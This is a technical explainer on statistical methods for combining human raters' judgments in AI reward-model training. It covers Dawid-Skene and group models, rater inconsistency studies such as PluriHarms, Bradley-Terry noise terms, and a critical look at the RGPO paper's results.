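Age made the most difference to the rankings. A language model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the United Kingdom, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. A ranking based mainly on young volunteers could therefore mislead a company with older customers.

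The correction covers only the traits in the model. Petrova and colleagues say they left out gender, education and socioeconomic status. People who work on Prolific may also differ from others of the same age, ethnicity and politics, perhaps by being more used to computers. Because participants chose their own topics, the census weights correct for who rated but not for what they rated. Health made up 12.9% of these conversations, about four times its share of topics on the French site.

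Raters who volunteer such personal details may be unusual too. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023) reports a survey that 270 contributors answered, most of them men, and notes that active contributors were probably more likely to respond. Weights based on such a survey would have the same bias.

Whether raters should match the general population depends on why the developer is asking. In Coyne's terms, raters should be representative of the public if they exercise authority on its behalf or if their answers serve as a poll of community opinion. But if the question is whether a drug dose is safe, the developer should choose raters for their expertise, and matching them to the census would make the answers worse. Even when raters should be representative, skill weights can undo the match by reducing the influence of a group that often disagrees with the majority.

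## When disagreement is not error

Dawid-Skene and occupancy models both assume that each item has one latent state, the same for every rater. This assumption is reasonable when raters check an AI response for a false date. But when they judge tone or offensiveness, two groups may each have a right answer of their own. The models then treat one group's honest votes as mistakes, so skill weights can leave a sincere minority with little or no influence on the result.

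### A sincere minority

Suppose every pair in a dataset contains a warm answer and a brisk one with the same content, in random left-right order. Suppose also that 70% of raters prefer warm answers, 30% prefer brisk ones, and each rater votes for their preferred style 90% of the time. The warm answer then gets 66% of the votes.

A Dawid-Skene model can fit these votes perfectly. It treats the warm answer as the better one in every pair and estimates an accuracy of 0.9 for the majority and 0.1 for the minority. The log-odds formula gives a minority rater's vote a weight of −2.20, so a vote for the brisk answer counts as strong evidence for the warm one. If seven majority raters choose the warm answer and three minority raters choose the brisk one, the model counts all ten votes in favor of the warm answer and puts the odds that it is better at 9^10, or about 3.5 billion to one. A test of fit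 would not reveal a problem, because the votes are independent once the analyst knows which answer is warm.

In most datasets, only some pairs turn on style. Suppose that in the remaining pairs, one answer contains a factual mistake, and all raters reject it 90% of the time. If each pair has enough raters for the model to settle on the majority's choice, the minority's results are:

| Share of pairs that turn on style | Minority's estimated accuracy | Weight of a minority vote |
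|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| One quarter | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Half | 0.50 | 0 |
| Three quarters | 0.30 | −0.85 |
| All | 0.10 | −2.20 |

These weights also apply to the factual pairs, where the minority who like brisk answers are as reliable as anyone else. Those raters lose influence over questions of fact because of their taste in style.

If 30% of raters flag a joke as harmful, the MacKenzie occupancy model wrongly treats the other 70% as having overlooked the harm.

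In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) simulated 150 raters, about 20% of them in a minority group, who supplied five ratings for each of 500 items. The two groups held opposite views on some of the items. Majority vote, the Dawid-Skene model, MACE and two similar models stayed accurate about the majority's views. As divisive items became more common, all five became less accurate about the minority's views, because the single label they infer for each item cannot match both groups when they disagree. MACE's estimates of rater competence correlated at only 0.58 with the true values, compared with 0.81 for a model that gave each group its own label. A developer who used MACE could wrongly conclude that good raters were careless.

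### Whether a rating expresses a preference

Some dissenting votes express no view. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should check whether ratings are preferences before deciding how to combine them. They divide ratings into four kinds, drawing on research into opinion surveys and decision-making. The examples, from PRISM, are scores out of 100 that one person gave to the same response on different occasions.

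| Kind of rating | What happens | Example | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no preference but has to answer | A friendly reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The rater forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret the rating cautiously |
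| Measurement artifact | The rater misreads the response or misunderstands the task | A reply that only repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | The rater has a real attitude, though perhaps an unsettled one | A reply agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 | Train on it, allowing for differences between people |

Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM for near-identical prompts that one person had scored at least 15 points apart, and found 136 such pairs among 683. Only 65 of these involved the same response, so some of the other gaps may reflect real differences in quality. In 44 cases, the prompt, response and model were identical, and the average gap was 35 points. They classified 25 of these 44 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference.

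The gaps are solid evidence of inconsistency, but the classification depends on the researchers' judgment. They called all 18 cases of small talk non-attitudes because they could think of no plausible reason to care about such exchanges. They also examined only contradictions, so the proportions do not show how common non-attitudes are among all ratings.

The second test used data from Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), who recruited 100 people for *PluriHarms* and asked each to score the same 150 prompts from 0 (benign) to 100 (most harmful). The researchers instructed raters to use their own values and deliberately chose many borderline prompts.

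Nobody rated a prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared the scores for seven pairs of similar prompts. They judged three pairs to be equivalent requests in different words, but 16.7% of the paired scores for these differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to one version of a request for help defeating a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to the other. In the remaining four pairs, one prompt seemed clearly worse, but 7.9% of the paired scores were in the opposite order by more than 15 points.

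A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent. Raters gave the two reactor requests average scores of 80 and 65. They may have reacted to superficial wording, as Ghafouri and colleagues conclude, or they may have seen a difference that the researcher did not.

### What the 18.6% figure means

Ghafouri and colleagues then gave raters an inconsistency score for each theme, such as self-harm or privacy:

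inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / average variance of equally many scores picked at random from the same rater

A ratio near 1 means that the rater's scores vary about as much within the theme as across all prompts, which the researchers interpret as a weak or absent preference. The more consistent half of raters scored harm 13.2 points higher on average than the less consistent half, and the correlation between a rater's inconsistency and average harm score was −0.65. Removing inconsistent raters would therefore leave ratings that are stricter on average and less variable.

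But the ratio measures how a person scores different prompts, so it can penalize good judgment. Suppose every theme contains equal numbers of mild and severe prompts. A rater who gives 10 to every mild prompt and 90 to every severe one tracks severity perfectly but has a ratio of about 1. Another rater who gives 90 to everything about weapons and 10 to everything about privacy has a ratio of 0 and counts as perfectly consistent, despite ignoring severity. The stricter group may therefore include people who apply blanket rules to whole topics.

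The paper's most prominent claim is that filtering out inconsistent raters flipped the majority label, harmful or not harmful, for 18.6% of prompts. Its appendix compares repeated draws of five raters from everyone with draws from only the more consistent half or only the less consistent half. Of the 150 prompts, the majority label flipped for 17 (11.3%) with the more consistent half and for 11 (7.3%) with the less consistent half. The 18.6% appears to be the sum of these two figures, but only the 11.3% comes from filtering out inconsistent raters. Removing a random half would also flip some labels, particularly with so many borderline prompts.

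Removing less consistent raters can flip a label without showing which label is right. Suppose 60% of the more consistent half of raters and 30% of the other half call a prompt harmful. The full group votes 55% to 45% for "not harmful", but removing the less consistent half flips the label. The raters who call the prompt harmful may have noticed a danger that the others missed, or they may object to a harmless question because of its topic. To tell which, a developer needs something other than the votes, such as a written policy or evidence about what people do with the answers. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether filtering on their measures improves a reward model.

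PluriHarms also tested whether age, education, politics, psychological traits and other characteristics predicted a rater's inconsistency, and found that they barely did. The theme accounted for about half of the variance that the model could not explain by traits, and the rater for about 11%. A developer should therefore expect to learn more by looking for topics that produce unstable ratings than by screening out types of people.

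### Why repeat ratings matter

Comparing different prompts mixes up instability with sensitivity to real differences. Asking the same person about the same item again avoids this. For scores on a numerical scale, the analyst can write:

y_ijt = m_i + b_j + g_ij + e_ijt

Here y_ijt is the score that rater j gives item i on occasion t, m_i is the item's average and b_j is the rater's general severity. The term g_ij is the rater's stable view of that particular item, beyond general severity, and e_ijt is noise that changes from one occasion to the next. If the four parts are unrelated, their variances add up:

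total variance = variance of m + variance of b + variance of g + variance of e

When each person rates each item once, the ratings are enough to estimate the sum of the variances of g and e, but not each variance separately. If the same person rates an item twice, both ratings share the same m, b and g. The difference between them is therefore only noise, with twice the variance of e.

Suppose stable views and noise together have a variance of 400 (a standard deviation of 20 points). If the differences between repeat ratings have a variance of 200, the noise variance is half that, or 100. Stable views account for the other 300, so a model of different viewpoints has a lot of real variation to learn from. If the differences have a variance of 700, noise accounts for 350 and stable views for only 50, so modeling each person's views would mostly mean fitting noise.

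For choices between options, a similar calculation gives:

share of disagreement due to noise = chance that one person's two votes differ / chance that two people's votes differ

In the example of warm and brisk answers, a person who votes twice on the same pair changes their answer 18% of the time, and two people disagree 45% of the time, so noise accounts for 40% of the disagreement between people. If everyone instead had the same mild preference and chose the warm answer 66% of the time, both figures would be 45% and all the disagreement would be noise. Collecting one vote per person on one pair cannot distinguish these cases.

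The calculation treats a change of mind as noise. It also assumes that people do not simply remember their first answer, which would make them look more consistent than they are.

### How often people contradict themselves

In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) collected the data needed for this calculation. Sixteen crowdworkers labeled 50 items in each of four language tasks, then relabeled them two weeks later. Their second answer differed from their first about 25% of the time. The last column of the table shows the formula above applied to the published averages.

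| Task | Same person agrees with earlier label | Two people agree | Share of disagreement due to noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether a phrase refers to something | 80.5% | 76.2% | 82% |
| Detecting offensive language | 74.4% | 68.3% | 81% |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 72.6% | 58.6% | 66% |
| Identifying positive or negative sentiment | 69.2% | 63.6% | 85% |
| All four | 74.2% | 66.7% | 77% |

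People mostly disagreed with each other no more than they disagreed with themselves. This was also true for offensive language, where researchers often attribute disagreement to different values. The study was small, however. Abercrombie and colleagues also chose items on which earlier annotators had disagreed, so typical items would probably produce fewer contradictions.

They had hoped that combining the two kinds of agreement would reveal why people disagree. They expected items to be subjective if people disagreed with each other but not with themselves, and ambiguous or difficult if people also disagreed with themselves. Two researchers then labeled items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, but the labels had no significant relationship with the agreement rates. The researchers often disagreed about the labels too, so the result may reflect the difficulty of naming a cause as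 much as a problem with the scheme.

Other studies show how much consistency depends on the task. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* found that people reversed their preferences more often when they had called one answer only slightly better, and it excluded those slight preferences when building and testing its reward model. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), people marked attempts at social influence in texts. Their agreement with their own earlier labels averaged 0.44 (0.51 for experts and 0.39 for others), on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of the changes may reflect learning. By contrast, raters in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) judged how similar two responses were, and their answers were highly stable after a long delay, even when the order of the responses was reversed.

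Developers could collect repeat ratings with little extra work. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. But 20 repeats are too few to rank individuals. At 75% agreement, the standard error is about 10 percentage points, while the 16 crowdworkers all fell between 67.5% and 81.5%. Pooling repeats across raters would give a much better estimate for each topic.

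*Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) proposes a consistency check that doesn't require raters to answer the same question twice. If a rater prefers A to B and B to C, but then prefers C to A, the three choices form a cycle and contradict one another. Someone who clicks at random produces a cycle 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible patterns are cycles. But a rater who always picks the longest answer never produces one.

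In *ARTICLE*, Dutta, Pandita and colleagues (2025) measure a rater's consistency by how well a language model can predict the rater's labels from ten examples. This avoids penalizing raters for disagreeing with the majority. In two datasets of offensive speech, removing the least predictable raters generally made the labels of Democrats, Republicans and Independents easier to predict. However, the test labels also came only from the remaining raters, so better prediction does not show that the labels were more valid. The method could also discard a rater whose coherent but unusual view is hard to infer from ten examples.

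### When raters read the question differently

A rater can be perfectly consistent and still answer a different question from the one the developer had in mind. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which may mean informative to one person, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. A rater who takes it to mean "supportive" will favor the comforting answer every time. In the variance formula, this habit and sincere differences of taste both go into g, so repeat ratings cannot separate them.

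In *Just a Strange Pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) analyzed 5,372 comments from people who had judged the safety of AI-generated images, and found that they read "harm" in different ways. Some raters cited moral concerns or danger to other people, while others objected to distorted faces or to images that did not match the prompt. The guidelines also influenced which images raters flagged and how they justified their choices.

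An annotator's consistent habits can be hard to interpret even with a simple set of labels. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) examined four annotators who judged whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral toward another. They agreed only moderately, and one used "contradiction" more than the others. That annotator might have a different standard for what counts as a contradiction, or might notice contradictions that the others miss.

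A developer can investigate a disagreement by asking raters more specific questions. Suppose raters disagree about which answer is more helpful but agree about which is more informative and which is more comforting. They see the answers the same way but differ over what "helpful" means or which quality matters more. Defining "helpful" in the instructions can separate these two causes. If the disagreement disappears, the raters had interpreted the question differently. If it remains, and some raters say they would still rather receive the other answer, their preferences differ and clearer wording will not change that. Interviews with a few raters can show which definitions to test.

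### The case for one standard

Supporters of a single standard can argue that a wrong drug dose harms a patient however many raters liked the answer. If a company publishes a content policy, users can reasonably expect every rater to apply the same rules, and they can criticize or appeal a written rule more easily than a rater's private values. In Coyne's terms, raters in these cases extend the designers' judgment or supply evidence, so a sincere rater can still be wrong.

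A second argument is that keeping all disagreement means keeping careless labels too. Ivey and colleagues note that methods trained on every individual label can give too much influence to mistakes and deliberate spam. With one standard, a developer can test raters on known answers, train those who misunderstand the rules, and use agreement to estimate the remaining errors.

Even when raters share a standard, one accuracy per rater may not be enough. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) describes two groups of workers, each expert on one type of item and ignorant of the other. Every item has a right answer, but majority vote can outperform the Dawid-Skene model because a worker's accuracy on one type does not predict their accuracy on the other.

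### The case for several groups

Researchers who favor modeling several viewpoints hold that giving a subjective item one label misrepresents the people who judged it. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) argues that two or more views can be plausible and that discarding the variation damages data, models and evaluation. Tian and Zhu (2012), in *Learning from Crowds in the Presence of Schools of Thought*, similarly distinguish tasks with one correct answer from subjective tasks with several reasonable ones. On this view, a safety system that learns only the majority's idea of harm fails everyone else, even if it predicts the majority's judgments accurately.

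Ivey and colleagues' NUTMEG model gives each item a separate true label for each group of raters. A rater either reports their own group's label or, as in MACE, ignores the item and answers from habit. This lets the model discount careless raters without treating a whole group as careless.

The model needs enough raters from each group to infer that group's views. In simulations, it needed five ratings per item to infer with 92% accuracy the views of a group that made up 30% of raters, and more than 15 for a group that made up 10%. With five randomly assigned raters, an item has a 59% chance of getting no raters from the smaller group, so assigning some raters from each group to every item would be more efficient than adding raters at random.

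Results on real ratings were mixed. The test used classifiers, not reward models, to predict how people of different ages, genders, races and education levels would label texts. Using NUTMEG's labels improved predictions of politeness ratings but made no significant difference for offensiveness. Demographic groups may be a poor guide to people's views. In PluriHarms, demographic and psychological traits explained about 2% of the variance in harm ratings, or 7% when combinations of traits were included. Li and colleagues nevertheless improved predictions by adapting AI safety models to individual raters.

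Preference data allow groups based on choices instead of demographics. If group g makes up a share π_g of the raters and has its own scores r_g, the Bradley-Terry model becomes:

P(A preferred to B) = Σ_g π_g sigmoid(r_g(A) − r_g(B))

In the warm-or-brisk example, an ordinary reward model scores the warm answer 0.66 higher than the brisk one, a mild preference that nobody holds. A two-group model can score it 2.20 higher for the majority and 2.20 lower for the minority. Given these learned scores, a rater who votes for brisk answers twice has a 97% probability of being in the minority. This approach requires a dataset that identifies raters and includes several ratings from each.

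A group model cannot show that a group's view deserves respect. If 30% of raters share a false belief about vaccines, their votes look like those of raters who all prefer brisk answers, and the model would give the false belief its own set of scores. Supporters of a single standard would say this preserves an error, though those who favor modeling several groups could reply that evidence can correct a belief about vaccines but not a preference about style.

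### Matching the model to the task

| Task | Suitable latent state | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Finding factual errors or broken code | One per item | Evidence from outside the ratings can settle disputes |
| Applying a detailed content policy | One per item for each version of the policy | The policy decides, except in cases it does not cover |
| Judging offensiveness or harm by personal values | One per group, or the full spread of ratings | Disagreement is part of what the developer wants to know |
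| Choosing tone, format or length | One per group or per person | Different users can receive different styles |
| Rating greetings and other small talk | Often none | Many raters may have no preference, so the form should let them say so |

A general question like "Which response is better?" combines several of these tasks. Developers could instead ask raters to check for errors first and then choose the answer they would rather receive. They could fit a Dawid-Skene or occupancy model to the error reports and a group model to the choices. A rater's taste for brief answers would then no longer reduce their influence over questions of fact.

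Some decisions still require a single answer. A chatbot can be warm with one user and brisk with another, but the company behind it usually needs one rule on whether it will explain how to make a weapon. A group model can show who would object to each rule and how strongly, but the company still has to choose one and justify it.

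## Using rater estimates in reward-model training

Once a developer has estimated how reliable each rater is, they can drop unreliable raters, replace the recorded labels, turn the labels into probabilities, give some votes more weight, or build each rater's errors into the Bradley-Terry formula. The same estimates can produce quite different reward scores depending on which method the developer uses.

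### Five uses of the same estimate

In the earlier example, a rater with accuracy 0.9 prefers response A, two raters with accuracy 0.6 prefer response B, and the Dawid-Skene model gives A a 0.80 probability of being better. The table shows the score gap that would fit best if the reward model were trained on this pair alone.

| Method | What the reward model trains on | Best-fitting gap, A minus B |
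|---|---|---|
| Equal votes | One vote for A and two for B | −0.69 |
| Dropping raters below 0.7 | One vote for A | No upper limit |
| Replacing the label | "A is better" | No upper limit |
| Soft label | "A is better" with probability 0.80 | 1.39 |
| Loss weights | A vote for A with weight 2.20 and votes for B with a total weight of 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Rater term in the likelihood | All three votes, with each rater's error rate | 2.40 |

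With a hard label, widening the reward gap in favor of the preferred response always improves the fit, so the gap has no upper limit. Real reward models train on many pairs with shared parameters, which keeps the gaps finite, but hard labels still push the predicted preference probabilities toward 0 or 1.

Dropping raters is the simplest method, and developers already use it in mild forms. Coyne notes that Anthropic's 2022 researchers banned a small number of workers whose work was very poor, but did not filter workers by agreement. They hoped that data from a large and varied crowd would be as useful as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. Stricter filters can discard useful information. For example, if ten independent raters with accuracy 0.6 all choose A, the odds that A is better are 58 to 1, while a single rater with accuracy 0.9 gives odds of only 9 to 1. Filtering can also flip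 majority labels, as it did in PluriHarms.

Replacing the label keeps every rater's vote but discards the uncertainty, so a pair with a probability of 0.51 trains the reward model in the same way as a pair with 0.99. A soft label, q, keeps the uncertainty by splitting the loss between the two answers:

loss = −q log sigmoid(r_A − r_B) − (1 − q) log sigmoid(r_B − r_A)

The value of q can come from the Dawid-Skene model or from a simple count. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026) describes a soft majority vote, which uses each answer's share of the votes. The two kinds of soft label mean different things. Suppose 100 raters with accuracy 0.7 judge a pair and 70 of them choose A. The vote share is 0.70, which gives a gap of 0.85. The Dawid-Skene probability that A is better is almost exactly 1, which gives a much larger gap. But the 70 votes may be strong evidence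 that A is only slightly better, so a Dawid-Skene label can make a reward model exaggerate the difference in quality.

Loss weights can reflect each rater's reliability as well as correct a dataset's mix of topics. Ghafouri and colleagues propose weighting each rater by a reliability score that combines several consistency checks, such as repeating a question or reversing the order of the responses. The score could be the average of the checks or the lowest result. A rater with 0.9 on three checks and 0.4 on the fourth would get a weight of 0.78 by the average and 0.4 by the minimum, so using the minimum would nearly halve the rater's influence.

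### A rater term in the Bradley-Terry model

The remaining method changes the formula for how raters choose. One common version gives rater j a parameter β_j:

P(rater j prefers A to B) = sigmoid(β_j(r_A − r_B))

When the scores of two responses differ by 1, a rater with β = 2 chooses the better response 88% of the time, and a rater with β = 0.5 chooses it 62% of the time. A rater with β = 0 guesses, and one with a negative β tends to choose the worse response. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) estimates each rater's β together with the rewards.

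The data cannot determine the scale of β, because doubling every score and halving every β_j leaves each product β_j(r_A − r_B), and therefore every predicted choice, unchanged. The developer has to set a scale, for example by requiring the average of log β_j to be zero. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) instead normalizes the scores before evaluating them.

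The reward scale affects the language model even though it does not affect the predicted votes. Doubling every reward has the same effect on training as halving the penalty for departing from the original model. If the developer hires more careful raters and resets their average β to 1, the same difference in quality will produce a larger reward gap, so the penalty may need adjusting.

Liu and colleagues point out that one β per rater can't capture skill that varies by subject. Some extensions let β vary with the type of prompt or the rater's background, but they need more ratings from each rater.

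Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, introduced a different rater term in a model called Crowd-BT. Rater j reports the preference that the Bradley-Terry model generates with probability η_j (eta), and reports the opposite with probability 1 − η_j:

P(rater j prefers A to B) = η_j sigmoid(r_A − r_B) + (1 − η_j) sigmoid(r_B − r_A)

As in the Dawid-Skene model, votes from a rater who performs at chance (η = 0.5) have no effect, and votes from a rater with η near 0 count toward the opposite choice.

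*How Humans Help LLMs* uses a model in which the rater reads carefully with probability q and otherwise flips a coin. This gives the same predictions as Crowd-BT with η = (1 + q)/2, so a rater who flips a coin on half the pairs has η = 0.75. The coin-flip model can't represent raters who are usually wrong, because its lowest possible accuracy is chance.

For close pairs, the β model and Crowd-BT are almost identical, but they disagree about lopsided ones:

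| Score gap | Chance of choosing the better response with β = 0.5 | Chance with η = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 56.2% | 56.1% |
| 1 | 62.2% | 61.6% |
| 4 | 88.1% | 74.1% |
| 8 | 98.2% | 75.0% |

A rater with a low β struggles with subtle differences but notices large ones, while a rater with a low η sometimes clicks without reading and so gets even the easiest pairs wrong. A developer could tell the two apart by including some pairs in which one response is nonsense.

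### Loss weights and noise terms

A loss weight changes how much a vote counts in training, while a noise term such as β or η changes what the vote implies about the scores.

Suppose the true gap between two medical answers is 2, and all the raters who see this pair have β = 0.5. They choose the better answer 73% of the time, so an ordinary Bradley-Terry model estimates the gap as 1. Giving all these votes a weight of 0.25 leaves the estimate at 1, because the weight scales the votes for both answers equally. A model with the correct β estimates the gap as 2, since a 73% share from raters this noisy implies a larger difference. If weak raters are concentrated in one subject, loss weights reduce that subject's influence but do not correct its underestimated gaps.

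The two methods also respond differently to a surprising vote. Suppose A leads B by 4 and someone votes for B. In an ordinary reward model, this vote pulls on the gap with a strength of 0.98. A loss weight of 0.5 halves the pull to 0.49, and β = 0.5 reduces it to 0.44. With η = 0.75, the pull is only 0.03, because under the Crowd-BT formula a vote against such a large lead is almost certainly a slip. This protects the scores from careless clicks, but it also makes an early mistake harder to correct and leaves a sincere dissenting vote with almost no effect.

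Despite its name, *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses its "reliability weight", w, as a noise term. The recorded choice matches the true preference with probability w and is otherwise the opposite. Because each comparison has its own w, the model could fit any unexpected vote either by changing the scores or by treating the vote as reversed. The method therefore has to assume that most comparisons are reliable, and it adds a penalty so that it discounts only a minority of them.

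### Tests of rater terms on rankings

Chen and colleagues tested Crowd-BT on a task with known answers. On a crowdsourcing site, 624 people compared pairs of passages from 491 documents and chose the passage that was harder to read. They made 12,728 comparisons, at most 40 each. The researchers checked how often each method put two documents of different reading levels in the right order.

| Method | Pairs in the right order |
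|---|---|
| Majority vote on each pair, then Bradley-Terry | 66.9% |
| Ordinary Bradley-Terry | 68.2% |
| Bradley-Terry with a variance for each rater, similar to β | 68.6% |
| Crowd-BT | 69.8% |

These figures use one setting of a parameter that keeps the scores from becoming extreme, but the methods ranked in the same order at every setting tested. The gains were small, probably because most raters were good. Crowd-BT estimated that about half were perfect. Majority vote did worst, probably in part because it gives a narrow split and a unanimous choice the same label.

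In simulations where most raters were usually wrong, Crowd-BT had the label-swapping problem described earlier. When average accuracy was 0.33 and the algorithm began by assuming that every rater was perfect, it ordered 11% of pairs correctly. It ordered 90% correctly when it started from each rater's results on five questions with known answers.

A rater term can also make rankings worse when each person supplies little data. Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, compared Crowd-BT with BBQ, which uses the coin-flip version of the rater term and adds prior distributions for the scores and the raters. They repeatedly resampled the raters and checked how often each method put the right AI model in first place:

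| Data | Bradley-Terry with priors but no rater term | Crowd-BT | BBQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| HUMAINE, over 100,000 comparisons of language models | 97.4% | 82.7% | 98.5% |
| Image compression, all raters | 75.3% | 85.5% | 99.3% |
| Image compression, raters who passed vision and display checks | 98.9% | 97.2% | 99.9% |

On HUMAINE, Crowd-BT did much worse than a model that ignores differences between raters. On the image data, removing raters who failed the checks improved that simpler kind of model almost as much as switching to BBQ did. This filter is safer than dropping people who disagree with the majority, because the checks measure eyesight and equipment, not opinions.

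The gains were mainly in identifying the best model. When all raters of the image data were included, all three methods produced full rankings that had a correlation of 0.92 with the reference ranking. Two of the researchers worked for Mabyduck, which sells rater-quality evaluation and paid for the image study.

Neither study included a Dawid-Skene model. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) compared Dawid-Skene with a simpler method that weights each person's vote by their agreement with the consensus, but it used simulated product labels. Dawid-Skene recovered 6 to 7 percentage points more of the true labels than majority vote. The simpler method barely improved on majority vote, and with three votes per item the two were identical. With so few votes, each person supplied a third of the consensus used to score them, so the weights were nearly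 equal.

Some of the simulated raters were adversarial, which favored Dawid-Skene. Without them, it led by 3.0 to 3.5 points. Its advantage may be smaller on preference pairs with randomized sides, where a full confusion matrix captures only position bias beyond what a single accuracy does.

### RGPO: Dawid-Skene labels for preference training

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, ICML 2026) tested whether Dawid-Skene estimates improve a language model trained on human preferences. Its method, Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), replaces labels and then weights the loss.

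RGPO reduces each rating to "A", "B" or "tie" and fits a three-class Dawid-Skene model. It then trains on the most probable label for each pair, discarding pairs where that label is "tie". A rater's reliability is the average of the three correct-answer probabilities in their confusion matrix.

For each remaining pair, RGPO adds up the reliabilities of the raters who chose A and of those who chose B, ignoring votes for a tie. If P is A's share of the total, the weight is:

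H = −P log₂ P − (1 − P) log₂(1 − P)

weight = ½ [tanh((1 − H)/λ) + 1]

H is the entropy, which is 1 for an even split and 0 for a unanimous vote. With λ = 1, the setting in the main experiments, an even split gets a weight of 0.50, a three-to-one split among equally reliable raters gets 0.59, and a unanimous vote gets 0.88. The weighting is mild, since an evenly split pair still counts more than half as much as a unanimous one. The weights depend mainly on how raters split, so a unanimous pair gets 0.88 whether its raters are reliable or not.

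One MultiPref prompt was a request for ways to keep food warm, and four raters split two to two on which response was better. Majority vote produces no winner from a tie, but RGPO estimated that response A was better and kept the pair with a low weight.

Huang and colleagues trained two language models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on helpfulness ratings. The ratings covered 10,461 pairs from MultiPref and 11,824 from HelpSteer2. They added RGPO to direct preference optimization (DPO) and to two variants of it, SimPO and IPO. They trained the comparison models with the same methods, but on labels that counted every rater equally.

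The table shows how many percentage points RGPO added to the win rate on two automatic tests. Arena-Hard contains 500 difficult user requests, and the AlpacaEval figures are adjusted for response length.

| Dataset | Training method | Llama, Arena-Hard | Llama, AlpacaEval | Qwen, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | DPO | +2.9 | +2.8 | −1.1 | +1.1 |
| MultiPref | SimPO | +1.5 | +2.8 | +2.4 | +7.0 |
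| MultiPref | IPO | +1.2 | +0.9 | −0.4 | +1.3 |
| HelpSteer2 | DPO | +1.7 | +3.0 | +2.1 | +2.1 |
| HelpSteer2 | SimPO | +20.0 | +11.7 | +8.2 | +7.5 |
| HelpSteer2 | IPO | +1.8 | +0.1 | +2.1 | +0.6 |

With DPO on MultiPref, Llama's Arena-Hard win rate rose from 43.7% to 46.6%. The median gain in the table is 2.1 points. The largest gain was 20 points, for Llama with SimPO on HelpSteer2. Ordinary training had cut its win rate from 36.9% to 6.1%, and RGPO raised it only to 26.1%, so skipping the training would have been better.

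Huang and colleagues report results from one random seed, so we can't tell how much the win rates would vary between training runs. Their test of λ gives some indication, because Llama's Arena-Hard win rate with DPO moved between 44.3% and 46.6% in no consistent direction across six values from 0.5 to 3. All six results beat the 43.7% baseline, but the main experiments used the λ with the highest win rate, a gain of 2.9 points. The average across the six was 45.3%, a gain of 1.6 points.

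### What produced RGPO's gains

Huang and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. These results are for Llama with DPO on MultiPref:

| Training data and weights | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Equal-vote labels, no weights | 43.7% | 35.6% |
| Weights without the Dawid-Skene step | 42.5% | 35.8% |
| Dawid-Skene labels, no weights | 45.4% | 37.5% |
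| Dawid-Skene labels and weights (RGPO) | 46.6% | 38.3% |
| Equal-vote labels after removing low-confidence ratings | 45.2% | 36.1% |

The Dawid-Skene labels account for most of the gain. Using the weights alone lowered the Arena-Hard result. A more aggressive version of RGPO used 1 − H directly as the weight, which gave evenly split pairs zero weight. It scored 35.5% on AlpacaEval, no better than ordinary DPO.

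However, the Dawid-Skene step may correct some labels, but it also removes many more pairs as ties. The share of pairs labeled as ties rose from 12% to 29% on MultiPref, which left about 7,400 training pairs instead of 9,200, and from 12% to 32% on HelpSteer2. If the extra ties were mostly close calls, removing them could improve training even if the Dawid-Skene model learned nothing useful about individual raters.

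Each pass through MultiPref took about 19% less time with RGPO, so the paper credits RGPO with more efficient training. But RGPO also trained on 19% fewer pairs, which is enough to explain the difference.

The confidence filter was meant to test whether removing doubtful data explains the gain. It removed ratings that people had marked as "not confident" or "random guess", and raised the Arena-Hard win rate by 1.5 points, about half of RGPO's gain. But it removed only 1,712 of 41,844 ratings, or 4%, so it does not show the effect of removing as much data as RGPO did. A better control would keep the equal-vote labels and remove the 3,037 pairs with the closest votes, matching the number of ties that RGPO discarded. Several training runs of each version would show whether the Dawid-Skene labels help beyond filtering.

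The results on HelpSteer2 give another reason to doubt that knowledge of individual raters produced the gains. The dataset has no rater IDs, so Huang and colleagues treated all ratings in the same list position as coming from one person, which gave six artificial raters. Their reliability scores ranged from 0.48 to 0.70. The researchers found that the level and spread of the scores differed between positions, so the positions carry some information. But if different people fill the same position on different pairs, its confusion matrix describes a mixture of people and can't be used to identify the reliable ones.

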